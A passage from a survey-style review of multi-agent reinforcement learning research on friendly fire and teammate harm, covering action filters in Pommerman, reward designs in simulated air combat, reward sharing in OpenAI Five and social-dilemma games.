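The planning programs that Perez-Liebana and colleagues tested also had to assign a value to teammates. These programs simulate possible futures and score them, without any learning. The researchers chose the scoring weights by hand, giving 0.1 for a living teammate and 0.13 for each enemy removed. The table shows the immediate value, under each scheme, of a bomb that kills one teammate and one enemy.

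| Scheme | Enemy dies | Teammate dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skynet | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Perez-Liebana and colleagues' planners | +0.13 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Huynh and colleagues, after the early rewards fade | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The game's own reward and that of Huynh and colleagues are given only at the end of the game, and in all four schemes losing a partner also affects the rest of the game. But the reward weights the designers chose differ enough that the same kill could bring no net gain for one agent and a net gain for another. If one of these agents killed more teammates than another, the difference would be partly due to the weights.

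### Counts of self-kills, but not of teammate kills

There seems to be no published count of how often Pommerman agents kill their teammates. The closest is an analysis of 6,400 games by Perez-Liebana and colleagues, who rewrote the game in Java partly to log events. They charted how many deaths came from an agent's own bombs, how many bombs agents placed and how many items they collected. A planner using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many random continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones, had the lowest share of self-kills in every setting. Another planner killed itself more often and placed about 30 more bombs per game. Results were very similar in team games and in games where everyone plays alone.

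Counts of self-kills are a poor substitute for counts of teammate kills, because even a selfish agent has reason to avoid its own flames and always knows its own position. Perez-Liebana and colleagues also counted some chain reactions as self-kills, so another agent's bombs may have caused some of the deaths in their total.

*Pow-Wow* doesn't report how often human players blew up their partners either, though Yoneda and colleagues did classify the messages that partners sent. After discarding ten matches, they had 80 games in which pairs drawn from 59 people faced a strong tree-search team. The people won 15, tied 17 and lost 48. Each game stopped at the first human death, since the survivor would have had nobody to talk to, so the games can't show what people do after losing a partner. But Yoneda and colleagues released the recorded states and actions, from which someone could probably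 trace each fatal bomb to its owner. That would give a human baseline, which no other environment discussed so far has.

The agents that Yoneda and colleagues trained sometimes killed themselves with their own bombs, so they could lose even to opponents that had no bombs. In *CATArena* (October 2025), language models wrote programs to play Pommerman without teams, and almost all of the programs failed. Some wandered without placing bombs, some did nothing, and some placed a bomb and failed to escape it.

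### Filtering out dangerous actions

Skynet's other protection for teammates was a filter, a set of hand-written rules that removed dangerous actions before the network chose. Two of the rules kept the agent from stepping into flames or into a cell from which it couldn't escape a bomb. A third stopped it from placing a bomb where an earlier bomb's blast would reach. The fourth stopped it from placing a bomb when its distance from its teammate, counted in rows plus columns, was less than their combined blast strength. Each agent starts with a strength of two, so at first the ban applied up to a distance of three.

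Filters of this kind make a large difference to learning. In the exploration paper, Gao and colleagues trained agents against motionless opponents, with and without a filter that removed moves certain to kill the agent itself. The agents learned the task with the filter, but without it they had not won a single game after five days. Borealis AI's released code, *pommerman-baseline* (2019), includes a player that picks at random among the actions its filter allows. This player won 34 to 45 percent of its games against three SimpleAgents, while an equal player would win about 25 percent. Much of a filtered agent's skill may therefore come from the filter. Other entrants also used filters, including Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019), who combined theirs with imitation of an expert player.

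The rule about teammates prevents the most obvious kind of friendly fire, dropping a bomb next to a partner, even before the agent has learned anything. But the rule is rough. It forbids a bomb when a teammate is one row down and one column across, even though that cell is outside the bomb's lines of fire. It also permits a bomb when a teammate is four cells away, which is close enough to walk into the blast within ten steps. The teammate's own filter should then keep it out of danger, provided it can see the bomb. With longer blasts, a partner can be in range but out of sight, and the agent's filter can only rely on where the agent last saw the partner.

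The rules also don't cover every way to kill a partner. None of them deals with where a kicked bomb will stop, and Skynet's filter treated moving bombs as if they stood still. An agent can also trap its teammate beside a bomb by trying to enter the same cell, a tactic that worked against SimpleAgent. Yoneda and colleagues saw both people and programs use it on opponents, and the filter doesn't stop an agent from doing it to a partner by accident.

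It is unclear how much the rule affects Skynet's chances of winning, because Gao and colleagues did not test Skynet without it. In the exploration paper, their pruning algorithm checks only the agent's own survival, and the resulting team won 65% to 76% of its games against a SimpleAgent team. Skynet, with the rule, won about 70%. This is weak evidence that the rule makes little difference to winning, because the two also differed in training. A team of CautiousAgents came seventh in the contest, which also suggests that agents can show restraint without performing much worse.

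The filter may weaken a team's play more against stronger opponents. It bans bombs near a partner, which can stop an agent from bombing an enemy that the two have cornered together. It also bans placing a bomb within another bomb's blast, which rules out deliberate chains. Yoneda and colleagues describe these chains as a common human tactic that the previous year's contest entries did not use. Gao and colleagues recognised that a filter biases strategy and suggested removing it once an agent has basic skills. That would put the teammate at risk, because an agent that has never been able to place a bomb beside its partner has never experienced the consequences and so has not learned to avoid it.

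Yoneda and colleagues made the filter less rigid by giving their agents the list of safe actions and letting them choose. They found this important for learning, though some agents still blew themselves up. Kartal and colleagues let a tree-search planner choose the moves in part of the training and taught the network to imitate it. Their agents learned faster and had fewer fatal accidents. A planner that ran 75 simulations per move helped more than one that ran 150, probably because it produced examples sooner. This method needs a simulator and a score for the outcome, but no list of forbidden moves. The games had two players and no teams, and a planner would spare a teammate only if its score took teammates into account.

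A designer who relies on a filter has to name each harm in advance, and a filter that protects the agent doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. The released filter is described as an upgrade of Skynet's, but the bomb rules in its documentation cover only the agent's own safety. A team that used it as documented would kill themselves less often but have no protection against bombing a partner. Pommerman is an easy case, with six actions and published rules, but the designers still left out kicks. A filter for the robot in the vase example would need a rule for the vase, another for the electrical socket, and a way to predict which movements would damage either.

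## Simulated air combat: three rewards for the same friendly-fire problem

The air-combat simulator that Selmonaj and colleagues used in 2025 identifies the aircraft that fired the fatal shot, so the experimenters could penalize the shooter alone. It also counts friendly kills separately from kills of enemies. In Pommerman, by contrast, an agent can't tell whose bomb killed its teammate, and nobody seems to have published a count of such deaths. Selmonaj and colleagues trained agents with three different rewards, so their study is one of the few direct comparisons of remedies for friendly fire.

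### The aircraft and what their agents observe

The simulator is two-dimensional. All aircraft fly at the same altitude, and the program updates only their speed and direction, typically in steps of a tenth of a second. The two types of aircraft are both based on the Dassault Rafale, a French fighter.

| | AC1 | AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest turn | 5° per second | 3.5° per second |
| Top speed | 900 knots | 600 knots |
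| Cannon cone | 10°, out to 2 km | 7°, out to 4.5 km |
| Chance of destroying an aircraft in the cone | 70% | 85% |
| Rockets | 5 | None |

The cannon can destroy any aircraft inside a cone in front of the nose without locking on to a target, so a teammate that crosses the cone is in danger. AC2's cone covers about three and a half times the area of AC1's, which gives a teammate more room to stray into it.

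Each agent observes its nearest enemy and its nearest teammate. It receives the teammate's position, speed and distance, and the angle each aircraft would have to turn to point at the other. The distance and these two angles are enough to work out whether either aircraft is in the other's cone. The agent doesn't observe whether its teammate is firing, although it did in an earlier version of the system, which *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) describes.

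The agents trained in two-against-two fights, with one aircraft of each type on each side. An agent's nearest teammate was therefore its only teammate, and the agent could always see it. This removes most of the ignorance that might explain friendly fire in other games, at least once an agent has learned what its weapons do.

The agents trained first against enemies that hovered in one place, then against enemies that moved and fired at random, and then against scripted enemies that attacked the closest agent and sometimes fled. Selmonaj and colleagues compared the rewards at the scripted stage because the enemies' behaviour was most predictable there. The enemies had 400 cannon shots and 8 rockets, and the agents had 200 and 5. After training, each team fought 1,000 evaluation episodes. A team won if it destroyed both enemies, lost if both its own aircraft were destroyed, and drew if each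 side still had an aircraft when time ran out.

### One burst under three rewards

The base reward is the sum of four terms:

*R*<sub>fight</sub> = *R*<sub>k</sub> + *R*<sub>d</sub> + *R*<sub>fr</sub> + *R*<sub>b</sub>

- *R*<sub>k</sub> is between 1 and 2 for destroying an enemy, and is higher for an attack from behind.
- *R*<sub>d</sub> is −2 if an enemy destroys the agent.
- *R*<sub>fr</sub> is −2 if the agent destroys a teammate.
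- *R*<sub>b</sub> is −5 if the agent leaves the map.

The 2023 version had no penalty for being shot down, so killing a teammate was the only combat mistake that directly reduced an agent's reward. In 2025 the group chose penalties large enough that the reward for a kill could not offset the penalty for a failure.

Selmonaj and colleagues write that the kill reward should encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the formula they print adds (*c*<sub>max</sub> − *c*<sub>rem</sub>)/*c*<sub>max</sub>, where *c*<sub>rem</sub> is the ammunition left. That term grows as the agent uses ammunition, so an agent trained on the printed formula would earn more for a kill after firing many shots than after firing few, which could encourage careless shooting. The formula may just be a misprint.

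The second reward, which they call friendly punishment, adds a penalty of −2 for the aircraft that its teammate shot down:

*R*<sub>FriPun</sub> = *R*<sub>fight</sub> + *R*<sub>fp</sub>, with *R*<sub>fp</sub> = −2 for the victim

The third, shared fraction, gives agent *i* its own base reward plus half of the base rewards of its teammates:

*R*<sub>ShFrac</sub> = *R*<sub>fight</sub><sup>*i*</sup> + 0.5 × Σ *R*<sub>fight</sub><sup>*k*</sup>, summed over every teammate *k*

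Suppose that one burst of cannon fire destroys an enemy and a teammate, and that the kill is worth 1.5. If the victim still receives its reward for that step, the two agents get the following:

| Reward | Shooter | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Friendly punishment | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | −2 |
| Shared fraction | 1.5 − 2 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 |

The shooter's immediate reward is the same in all three cases. Friendly punishment adds a penalty only for the victim. Sharing adds nothing to the shooter's penalty, because the base reward gives the victim no penalty to share. If the group had combined the two changes, the shooter would have received half of the victim's −2 as well, for a total of −1.5. The group didn't report testing that combination or a larger penalty for the shooter.

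Under the base reward, an aircraft loses 2 if an enemy shoots it down but nothing if a teammate does. An aircraft that an enemy is about to shoot down therefore scores higher if its teammate shoots it down first. Friendly punishment removes this difference by penalizing both deaths equally.

Sharing does affect the shooter's later rewards, since a dead teammate earns no more kills to share. Under the base reward, each type of aircraft earned about 1 per episode on average, so an agent that shares rewards might lose about half a point if a teammate dies at the start of a fight. But teammates can also bring shared penalties. If a teammate is about to fly off the map, the agent will lose 2.5 as its share of the −5 penalty, but it would lose only 2 by shooting the teammate down first. This is presumably rare among trained agents, but agents early in training probably leave the map often.

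### How much risk the base reward allows

The penalty of 2 still doesn't deter some risky shots. If an agent has a probability *p* of destroying an enemy and *q* of destroying its teammate, its expected immediate reward for firing is 1.5*p* − 2*q*. For AC1, with *p* at 0.7, this is positive as long as *q* is below 0.525. An agent that maximized only its immediate reward would therefore fire with a 70% chance of destroying the enemy and a 50% chance of destroying its teammate.

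If the teammate is certain to be in the cone, *q* is also 0.7 and the expected reward for firing is −0.35. Even then, firing can be the better choice in self-defence. Suppose the enemy will certainly shoot the agent down unless the agent destroys it now. The expected reward is −2 for holding fire and −0.95 for firing: 1.05 for the likely kill, −1.4 for the likely loss of the teammate and −0.6 for the 30% chance that the enemy survives and shoots. An agent that has learned this reward well will therefore sometimes sacrifice its teammate, and friendly punishment does not change this calculation.

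### Fewer friendly kills and more draws

No reward was clearly better in the training curves. In the evaluation fights, agents trained with the base reward did best and those trained with the shared fraction did worst. Friendly punishment led to fewer friendly kills but noticeably more draws, so Selmonaj and colleagues judged the risk of friendly fire worth accepting and kept the base reward.

The base reward already includes a penalty of 2 for the shooter, and the comparison had no version without it. The result therefore supports leaving out one extra penalty for the victim, but it isn't evidence that agents fight better when friendly fire carries no penalty at all.

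The result also depends on using wins as the measure. None of the three rewards has a term for winning, so the win rate is a hidden score, while the agents do learn from friendly kills. Under friendly punishment, the agents' own aircraft were also shot down slightly less often, so a commander who wanted to bring aircraft home might prefer it, even with more draws.

With sharing, average reward during training was higher than under the base reward for AC1 aircraft and lower for AC2 aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment and suggest that sharing may produce lazy agents, which collect reward from a teammate's work. AC2 is slower than AC1 and has no rockets, so it has a more capable partner to rely on.

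The gap between the two aircraft may be larger than their averages suggest. If each average includes half of the teammate's reward, two aircraft that kept earning 1 each from their own fighting would both average 1.5 without playing any better. With hypothetical averages of 1.3 for AC1 and 0.7 for AC2, AC1 would be earning about 1.27 from its own fighting and AC2 only about 0.07, so sharing can hide that an aircraft contributes almost nothing.

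The group published detailed counts of kills and losses only for the base reward and friendly punishment. Sharing made the team worse at fighting, but it isn't clear whether it increased or reduced friendly fire.

### Sparing teammates or fighting less

Selmonaj and colleagues charted kills, losses and friendly kills for each type of aircraft, and they describe a slight reduction in all three with friendly punishment. Agents that fought less would produce the same pattern.

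The ratio of enemies to teammates killed would help separate the two explanations. Suppose that a team trained on the base reward destroyed 1,400 enemies and 100 teammates in 1,000 fights, and a team trained with friendly punishment destroyed 1,260 enemies and 90 teammates. Friendly kills would have fallen by 10%, but the second team would be no more careful about whom it hit, because both teams would have killed one teammate for every 14 enemies. If the second team had killed only 50 teammates, or about one for every 25 enemies, it would have learned to spare them. A drop from 100 to 90 could also be chance, since two such counts typically differ by about 14 even when nothing has changed. The group's account mentions no repeated training runs, which would help rule this out.

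Friendly kills per shot would be an even better measure, because a count of friendly kills means little without the number of shots, just as a count of teammate kills in Pommerman means little without the number of bombs. The simulator already tracks each aircraft's ammunition.

The added penalty never reaches shooters directly, which is another reason to doubt that they became more careful. A potential victim can't stop its teammate from firing, but it can stay out of the cone. AC2's cone is 4.5 km long on a map 30 km wide, so an AC1 that avoids it will often have to stay away from its partner's fight. The two would then attack together less often, which would reduce both friendly and enemy kills and produce more draws. This explanation fits the results, although the group didn't report how far apart teammates flew.

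The penalty could also have affected shooters indirectly. Each type of aircraft has its own neural network, but the two networks share one layer, so an update after AC2's death also slightly changes AC1's behaviour. In addition, during training another part of the network estimates future reward from the observations and actions of all the aircraft.

A more direct experiment would leave the victim's reward at zero and vary only the shooter's penalty. Raising it from 2 to 4 would halve the risk that AC1 should accept in the example above, from 52.5% to about 26%. If friendly kills per shot fell while enemy kills per shot stayed the same, the agents would have learned to choose their shots more carefully. The group's released code, *hhmarl 2D*, saves the evaluation metrics to a file and lets users set the fraction of reward that teammates share, so a researcher could run this kind of comparison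 without building a new simulator.

### Penalties that make agents avoid the fight

Caution of this kind can appear without any teammates. In a shooting game in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025), an agent that received a penalty of 400 for being shot learned to hide behind mountains instead of trying to win. Halving the penalty gave a more balanced policy. The experimenters also penalized attempts to fire without ammunition, and had to lower that penalty to 10 because higher values led the agent to stop shooting altogether. Friendly punishment also raises the average penalty for being shot, so it could encourage hiding even if the agents learned nothing specific about their teammates.

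A penalty can also be too small relative to the other rewards an agent can earn. Selmonaj and colleagues trained a separate escape policy, for aircraft that should avoid combat, using only the penalties for being shot down, killing a teammate and leaving the map. They then added a bonus of 0.1 for every step the aircraft spent more than 13 km from its opponents. Twenty such steps offset the penalty for killing a teammate, and an episode could last 300 steps. The agents survived for less time with this bonus, and the group explained that it could outweigh the penalty for being destroyed. The penalty for a friendly kill was the same size, so the bonus would have weakened its effect too.

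The right size for a friendly-fire penalty therefore depends on the rest of the reward. The same −2 penalty could make one agent avoid combat but barely affect another that collects a bonus at every step.

### A commander with no penalty for friendly kills

The fight and escape policies were the lower level of the system. After training them, the group kept them fixed and trained a commander, a policy that assigns each aircraft to escape or to attack one of its two nearest enemies. The commander updates these assignments after about ten steps, or sooner after an important event such as the loss of an aircraft.

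The commander receives 1 when an aircraft kills an enemy, −1 when an aircraft is destroyed and −2 when one leaves the map. It can also gain or lose 0.1 depending on the quality of an order. This reward leaves out the penalty for friendly kills. The −1 may still apply when a teammate fired the shot, since the definition doesn't specify who destroyed the aircraft. If it does, a burst that kills an enemy and a teammate gives the commander 0, compared with +1 if the −1 covers only enemy fire.

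Some protection remains because the aircraft still fly with policies trained with the −2 penalty, but those policies control only how an aircraft carries out its orders. The commander earns 0.1 for ordering an attack on an enemy less than 5 km away and within 15° of the aircraft's nose, even if a teammate is in between. It observes the two nearest teammates, so it could learn to avoid such orders, but its reward gives it little incentive to do so. This is a case of omission at the upper level, although the lower level has the right penalty.

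Selmonaj and colleagues compared 16 versions of the commander by wins, losses and draws. The best won 63.7% of its three-against-three fights, lost 16.2% and drew the rest, and it ordered aircraft to fight 87.1% of the time. They didn't report how many teammates its aircraft shot down, so the effect of leaving out the penalty is unknown.

The group also tested larger teams of up to 15, but an aircraft using the fight policy still observed only its nearest teammate. In a team of 15, the other 13 could fly into its cone unseen. It had also learned to fight beside a single partner, so it had no practice at avoiding several teammates at once.

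The group noticed another form of teammate harm. In some fights where the agents greatly outnumbered the enemy, aircraft fled the map despite orders to fight. The group treated this as a failure, probably caused by too little training in such uneven fights. A fleeing aircraft receives a penalty of 5 for leaving the map, but the base reward doesn't account for the loss to the teammates it abandons.

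### What later simulations record

The same group paid less attention to friendly fire in its next simulator. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) moved to three dimensions and realistic flight physics in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the policies that fly and shoot in one-on-one fights, with no teammates to hit. These policies observe only their own aircraft and the nearest enemy, because the group thought that information about other aircraft might interfere with precise flying. The rewards include no term for friendly kills, though each shot carries a penalty of 0.1.

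The description doesn't specify whether the cannon can hit a teammate. If it can, the shooting policy will fire even when a friendly aircraft is in the way, because it cannot see teammates. An aircraft in the firing zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each step, or 96% over two steps. The commander observes the nearest teammate, but its reward covers only kills, crashes and losses to the enemy. The teams won 90% of three-against-three fights and 83% of ten-against-ten fights, and these rates would include any wins in which agents shot down teammates.

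Other recent simulators either exclude friendly fire or don't measure it. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), two aircraft fight two others with long-range missiles, and only enemy missiles and the edge of the map can destroy an aircraft. *TABX* is closer to the cannon cone, since its units attack an area in front of them instead of choosing a target. But the attack damages only enemies, so agents don't need to check for teammates before they strike.

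*DRG-MAPPO* (2026) rewards the whole team for each kill and penalizes it for each death, with no separate term for friendly kills. If its missiles can hit teammates, an agent that shot one down would share the penalty for the death, which did not happen under any of the three rewards in the 2025 comparison. But the penalty would be the same if an enemy had fired the missile, so the shooter would have the same problem of misplaced blame as Skynet in Pommerman.

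Friendly fire also seems to be a low priority in the field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) groups the limitations that researchers report under sensors, variety of scenarios, communication and computing time, and doesn't list friendly fire. Of the 22 studies in its summary table, 12 involve only one agent, which has no teammates to harm.

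A better way to score the trade-off comes from a shooting game for people. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) tests players who get help from an AI agent, and its score combines two separate rates:

Score = 100 × (share of enemies shot)<sup>1.2</sup> × (share of friendlies spared)<sup>2</sup>

A player who shoots 80% of the enemies and no friendlies gets about 77. One who shoots every enemy and 20% of the friendlies gets 64, and one who never fires gets 0. The score also penalizes the kind of caution that might explain the air-combat result. A player who shoots 80% of the enemies and 20% of the friendlies gets 49, but halving both percentages lowers the score to 27.

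## A survival game and Dota 2: sharing reward among teammates

In the air-combat study, reward sharing did little to penalize friendly fire directly, because an aircraft received no penalty for being shot down by a teammate and so had none to share. How well sharing protects teammates depends on how much the agents share and on which losses their individual rewards include.

The best-known example is OpenAI Five, a team of agents that learned to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the degree of sharing "team spirit" and calculate each agent's reward as:

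*r*<sub>i</sub> = (1 − *τ*) × *ρ*<sub>i</sub> + *τ* × *ρ*<sub>mean</sub>

Here *ρ*<sub>i</sub> is the reward agent *i* earned itself, *ρ*<sub>mean</sub> is the team's average reward, and *τ* is team spirit. When *τ* is 0, each agent receives only its own reward. When *τ* is 1, all five agents receive the average, which is a pure team reward.

Each player in Dota 2 controls one character, called a hero, and an OpenAI Five hero loses 1 point when it dies. The table shows how team spirit spreads that loss. The last column gives the largest loss to one teammate that an agent should accept to gain 1 point itself.

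| Team spirit | Hero that dies | Each of its four teammates | Acceptable loss to a teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | No limit |
| 0.3 | −0.76 | −0.06 | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | −0.36 | −0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 1 |

At a team spirit of 0.8, an agent's own points still count more than twice as much as a teammate's. Even at 1, where reward is fully shared, harming a teammate increases an agent's reward whenever the rest of the team gains more than the teammate loses.

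If a hero's death didn't lower its own reward, the death would cost its teammates nothing at any level of team spirit.

### A survival game in which the first death costs nothing

In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) built a game in which agents move around a walled room, hit one another with a short weapon and pick up items that restore health. A circular safe zone shrinks and moves during the game, and agents outside it steadily lose health.

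Fanti tried three levels of competition. At the lowest, an agent earns 1 for every step it is alive, and the game continues until everyone is dead. At the medium level, it also loses 1 for every step it is dead, and the game ends when only one agent or team is left. At the highest level, it also earns 100 for a kill and loses 100 for dying. Two lone agents played four variants of the game, and two teams of two played another four. Some variants had boxes that agents could break and put back. Training lasted 10 million steps in each variant.

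At the medium level, the lone agents learned not to attack each other. In the variant without boxes, they used their weapons constantly when nobody was near but almost stopped when the opponent came within reach. Killing the only opponent ends the game, and the survivor stops earning 1 per step, so agents can learn this restraint even if the reward assigns no value to the opponent's life. At the lowest level, where the game continues after a kill, agents almost always attacked an opponent in range.

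Agents made few kills even when the reward for a kill was 100. With Fanti's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 per step while it waits gets the same total discounted reward whenever it makes the kill, so it has no reason to fight early. Fanti also concluded that the reward for kills was too small to encourage combat.

In the team games, agents usually attacked any opponent in range. One member of a team often died early outside the safe zone while its partner survived much longer. Fanti points out that the first death did not directly affect the team's reward, and suggests this led to "more tolerance for sloppy teammates".

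The cause was more how the team's reward was defined than the fact that it was shared. At the medium level, a team with one survivor earns 1 per step, the same as a team with two. If the team had instead received the average of its members' individual rewards, the reward would still have been fully shared, but a death would have cut it from 1 to 0 per step.

Fanti made teammates in this game immune to each other's attacks, so they could harm each other only through neglect or abandonment. Agents could give healing items to a partner but never did. Health had no upper limit, so an agent lost nothing by using each item immediately.

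The evidence for Fanti's suggestion is thin. Fanti seems to have trained each variant only once, and mentions chance as another possible reason the team agents kept attacking. The two kinds of game also differed in more than reward sharing. Killing one of two opponents does not end a team game, so the team agents had less reason to spare an opponent than the lone agents did.

Early deaths outside the safe zone were also more common after 10 million training steps than after 4 million, although the reward was the same throughout. Fanti thinks the agents may have learned that other agents were dangerous and spread out to avoid them, sometimes leaving the safe zone.

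### How OpenAI Five's team spirit changed

OpenAI Five trained for ten months and beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. Its reward included the losses that Fanti's team reward left out. A hero lost 1 for dying and up to 2 for losing health. Both penalties applied to that hero's own reward and affected teammates' rewards only through team spirit.

Berner and colleagues wanted agents to act for the whole team, which corresponds to a team spirit of 1. But they started at 0.3 and raised it during training, because a lower setting gave each agent a clearer signal while it was learning to fight.

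A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount. With full sharing (team spirit of 1), a hero needs five times as many tries to detect an action's effect on its own reward as it would with no sharing. With team spirit at 0.3, it needs only about 2.5% more. But compared with the same no-sharing baseline, detecting an equal effect on one teammate's reward takes 164 times as many tries at 0.3, and only five times as many at 1. An agent with low team spirit can therefore become a skilled fighter long before it learns to protect its teammates.

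Short training runs support starting with little sharing. Agents with no sharing improved fastest at first, but those with team spirit at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. The comparison covered only agents with skill ratings up to about 175, while OpenAI Five eventually passed 250. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to work best later in training but did not test this. When they repeated the whole training process with a simpler schedule, the new agents reached OpenAI Five's level with team spirit at 0.8, so full sharing was not necessary to play that well.

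Full sharing may have helped agents handle the Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon that a hero drops when it dies and that anyone on either team can pick up. In the repeated run, agents got worse once they could buy it. The original run added the weapon only after team spirit reached 1, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this is why it avoided the problem. When a weapon passes between teammates, individual rewards can shift a lot while the team's average changes less.

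The penalty for a death also shrank during each game. Heroes grow much stronger over time, so to keep late events from dominating the reward, Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 45 minutes, about the length of a normal game, the death penalty is 0.1. With full sharing, a death then lowers each hero's reward by 0.02, while a win adds 5. Late in the game, a hero therefore has little reason to keep a teammate alive except that the teammate helps the team win.

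The tests of team spirit compared skill ratings. They didn't measure how often heroes died or abandoned one another, so they are evidence about learning to win but don't show whether sharing reward reduced harm to teammates.

### Killing a friendly unit to help the team

Dota 2 also rewards some attacks on a player's own side. Each team has a steady stream of creeps, computer-controlled fighters that march towards the enemy base. Killing an enemy creep earns gold and experience, which make a hero stronger. Players call killing a friendly creep first "denying", because the enemy then gets less experience.

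DBLTAP's player guide *How to Deny Creeps in Dota 2* explains that a player can damage a friendly creep only after its health drops below half. Denying creeps keeps the fighting further from the enemy's tower, which is safer for the player's hero.

OpenAI Five's heroes earned a reward of 0.15 for each deny. Berner and colleagues also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own, so heroes benefited from any reward the enemy missed.

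A deny counts as friendly fire, but it helps the team, and the creep was probably about to die anyway. A count of every friendly unit the agents killed could therefore rise as they learned to play better. A useful count would have to separate heroes from creeps and, ideally, estimate whether each unit would have survived without the attack.

Denying also shows a limit of reward sharing. Creeps don't learn and have no rewards of their own, so even at full team spirit, sharing gives agents no reward for keeping them alive. The same would be true of a bystander, because sharing protects only those whose losses the designer has already included in a reward.

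### Agents that let others do the work

Sharing reward can also make agents lazy, as Selmonaj and colleagues suspected in air combat. In their paper on *SocialJax*, a set of games for testing cooperation, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general risk when all agents receive the same reward. Lazy agents can also harm teammates by staying out of a fight and leaving them outnumbered.

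An agent's own score is a poor test of laziness. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained seven agents in Clean Up, a game where apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean. Before training with shared rewards, three agents cleaned at the start but went to pick apples as soon as some appeared. After that training, one of the three cleaned full-time. It picked no apples and earned nothing itself, but the others depended on its work.

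In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) uses agents whose networks first estimate concepts that people can understand, such as a teammate's position, and then use these estimates to choose an action. To test for laziness, an experimenter can replace one of the estimates and measure how far performance falls. If false estimates of an agent's own situation barely change the team's result, the agent probably wasn't contributing much.

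Grupen also found that sophisticated coordination required a shared reward, but that sharing reward did not make agents treat one another fairly. In a pursuit game, teams learned strategies in which one agent made most of the captures.

Raising team spirit gradually is one way to address these problems, and keeping the individual and team rewards separate is another. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) trained four simulated bodyguards to protect a VIP in a crowd. The team lost reward when bystanders threatened the VIP, and each bodyguard lost reward for standing too close or too far away. When the two rewards were combined into a single number, learning tended to alternate between favoring one and favoring the other.

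Sheikh and Bölöni instead gave each bodyguard two critics (networks that estimate future reward), one for the team's reward and one for the bodyguard's own. This gave better and more stable results than the standard algorithm did with the combined reward. But the method still adds the two critics' corrections together, so making one reward much larger can still leave the other with little effect.

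### How much sharing cooperation needs

Guo and colleagues tested five levels of reward sharing in nine games where agents can gain by acting against the group's interest. They measured sharing as the weight of a point earned by another agent relative to a point an agent earns itself. On this scale, a team spirit of 0.3 in OpenAI Five corresponds to 0.08, and 0.8 corresponds to 0.44. The table shows the average reward in five of the games.

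| Game | No sharing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

All nine games needed some sharing for good results, but the amount varied widely. Coop Mining, where agents can dig for iron alone or for more valuable gold together, needed a sharing level of only 0.25. Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away, needed full sharing.

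Coins is the closest of these games to friendly fire, because one agent's action directly reduces the other's reward. Each of the two agents has its own colour of coin. In the game's standard rules, an agent that takes the other's coin gains 1 point and the owner loses 2. Taking the coin has no net benefit once the owner's points count half as much as the taker's own, and the results level off at that point. By the same reasoning, a reckless shot that gains the shooter as much as a teammate loses would need full sharing to deter it. If the shooter gains more than the teammate loses, no level of sharing in the table would be enough.

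In Clean Up, agents earned nearly twice as much with sharing at 0.5 as with full sharing. Results at 0.5 varied considerably between runs, but by much less than this gap. Guo and colleagues think that keeping some individual reward helped agents learn which of their own actions had led to reward.

Willis and colleagues looked for the largest share of its own reward that an agent could keep while still cooperating, which they called the self-interest level. They first trained agents without sharing, so that the agents could learn selfish habits, and then increased sharing in stages. With seven agents and five training runs, the level was about 25% in Clean Up and 29% in Commons Harvest, a game where agents can destroy a patch of apples by picking the last one. If the agents shared rewards equally, each would keep 14% of its own.

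In Commons Harvest, each agent had to value another agent's point about 40% as much as its own. Guo and colleagues found that full sharing was necessary in Harvest: Open, a closely related game. The two studies used different maps, training methods and tests of success, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how much sharing a new environment will need.

Sharing reward did not help at all in Externality Mushrooms, a third game that Willis and colleagues tested. Eating a green mushroom gives every agent a small reward, while eating a red one gives a larger reward to the eater alone. Eating either kind also makes more of that kind grow, so green mushrooms are the better choice in the long run even for a selfish agent. Agents that started with all five players present did not learn this and ate almost only red ones. Agents that began alone and gained companions one at a time learned to eat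 more green ones without sharing reward. The first group failed because they did not know what their actions did, which a change in training could fix without changing the reward.

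## SafeLife and Craft-World: penalties for impact on the environment and on others

Reward sharing accounts only for those whose losses the designer has included in some reward. Impact penalties are meant to remove the need to specify those losses, by penalising an agent for any kind of change it makes. SafeLife (2019) is a game for measuring damage to the environment, and it has no other agents. In Craft-World (2021), an agent can take a key that the next agent needs.

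### A board of living cells

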